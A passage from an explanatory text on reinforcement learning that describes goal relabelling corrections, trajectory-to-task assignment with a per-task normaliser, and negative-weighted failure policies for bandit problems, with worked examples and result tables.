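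For several goals, the trainer fits a second policy to the same data without the goal as an input, so this policy learns the average behaviour. Dividing the goal-conditioned policy by the average policy leaves a factor proportional to how often each action reaches the goal. The trainer multiplies the current policy for that goal by this factor and rescales the result. In the example, the probability of the better action rises from 90% to 93%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%.

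They compared this correction with the ordinary method on five simulated tasks, including opening a door and landing a spacecraft:

| Version of the tasks | Median improvement from the correction |
|---|---|
| Original | 3% |
| Biased distribution of actions | 149% |
| Biased distribution of goals | 62% |

The correction made little difference on the original tasks because their data were close to uniform. In a small navigation problem where one goal was nine times as common as the other, the ordinary method learned a near-optimal policy only for the common goal. With the correction, it learned near-optimal policies for both goals.

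The convergence proof for the corrected method needs a further restriction. The trainer may reuse a trajectory for another goal only if the policies for the two goals would have produced it with nearly the same probability. Eysenbach and colleagues left this restriction out of their main experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice.

### Assigning trajectories to tasks

Relabelling is harder when the tasks have graded rewards, because every trajectory earns something on every task. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, assign a trajectory to each task with a probability proportional to

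(frequency of the task) × exp(reward on the task) / Z(task)

They estimate Z(task), the average exponentiated reward on that task, from the other examples in the batch.

Suppose two trajectories earn 10 and 8 on an easy task, and 1 and 3 on a hard one. Without Z, the easy task gets 99.7% of the training examples, even though the second trajectory is the better example for the hard task. Dividing by Z assigns the first trajectory to the easy task 88% of the time and the second to the hard task 88% of the time, so each task gets half of the examples. Because the reward here determines which context a training example has, omitting Z can leave the policy with almost no data for a hard task.

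Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with a different target speed for each task. They collected 1,000 demonstrations, removed the task labels and added a constant to all rewards for the first task. Without Z, the method assigned too many demonstrations to that task, and the resulting policy performed much worse. Including Z cancelled the constant.

The constant for each task corrects for differences in difficulty and scale, but not for luck. The weight still depends on the exponentiated reward of a single trajectory, so a risky choice that happened to succeed is still treated as a good example for the task.

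### Negative weights for failures

Reward-conditioned policies also learn what the data policy did when it failed. Xu, Tajaddodianfar and Allison (2024), in *Improving Reward-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Armed Bandits using Normalized Weight Functions*, use this information in bandit problems, where each attempt consists of a single action. With rewards of 0 and 1, they combine the policies for the two requests:

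π(a) = λ π(a | reward 1) + (1 − λ) π(a | reward 0)

The two weights add up to 1, but λ can be greater than 1, which makes the weight on the failure policy negative. The only limit is that no action may have a negative probability. (This normalisation applies to the requested rewards and does not balance different contexts.)

In Russo's example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the largest possible λ is 50.5. With that λ, the new policy always chooses the better action, whereas requesting a reward of 1 barely changes the data policy.

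With more than two actions, the largest λ usually removes only one of them. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule, which subtracts the failure policy from the success policy, sets negative results to zero and rescales. They compared the methods on ten actions with low success rates, using 1,000 random attempts as data:

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.082 |
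| Request a reward of 1 | 0.131 |
| Best λ | 0.136 |
| Subtraction rule | 0.157 |

In further simulations, the subtraction rule was competitive with standard bandit algorithms, particularly when there were many actions and few successes. When the best action depended on a context, the standard algorithms did better if successes were common, and the subtraction rule did best in the setting where successes were rarest. Xu and colleagues offer no convergence proof.

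Negative weights also remove the caution of success conditioning. If each of Russo's two actions were tried 1,000 times, the worse action would have more successes about a third of the time, and the subtraction rule would then always choose it.
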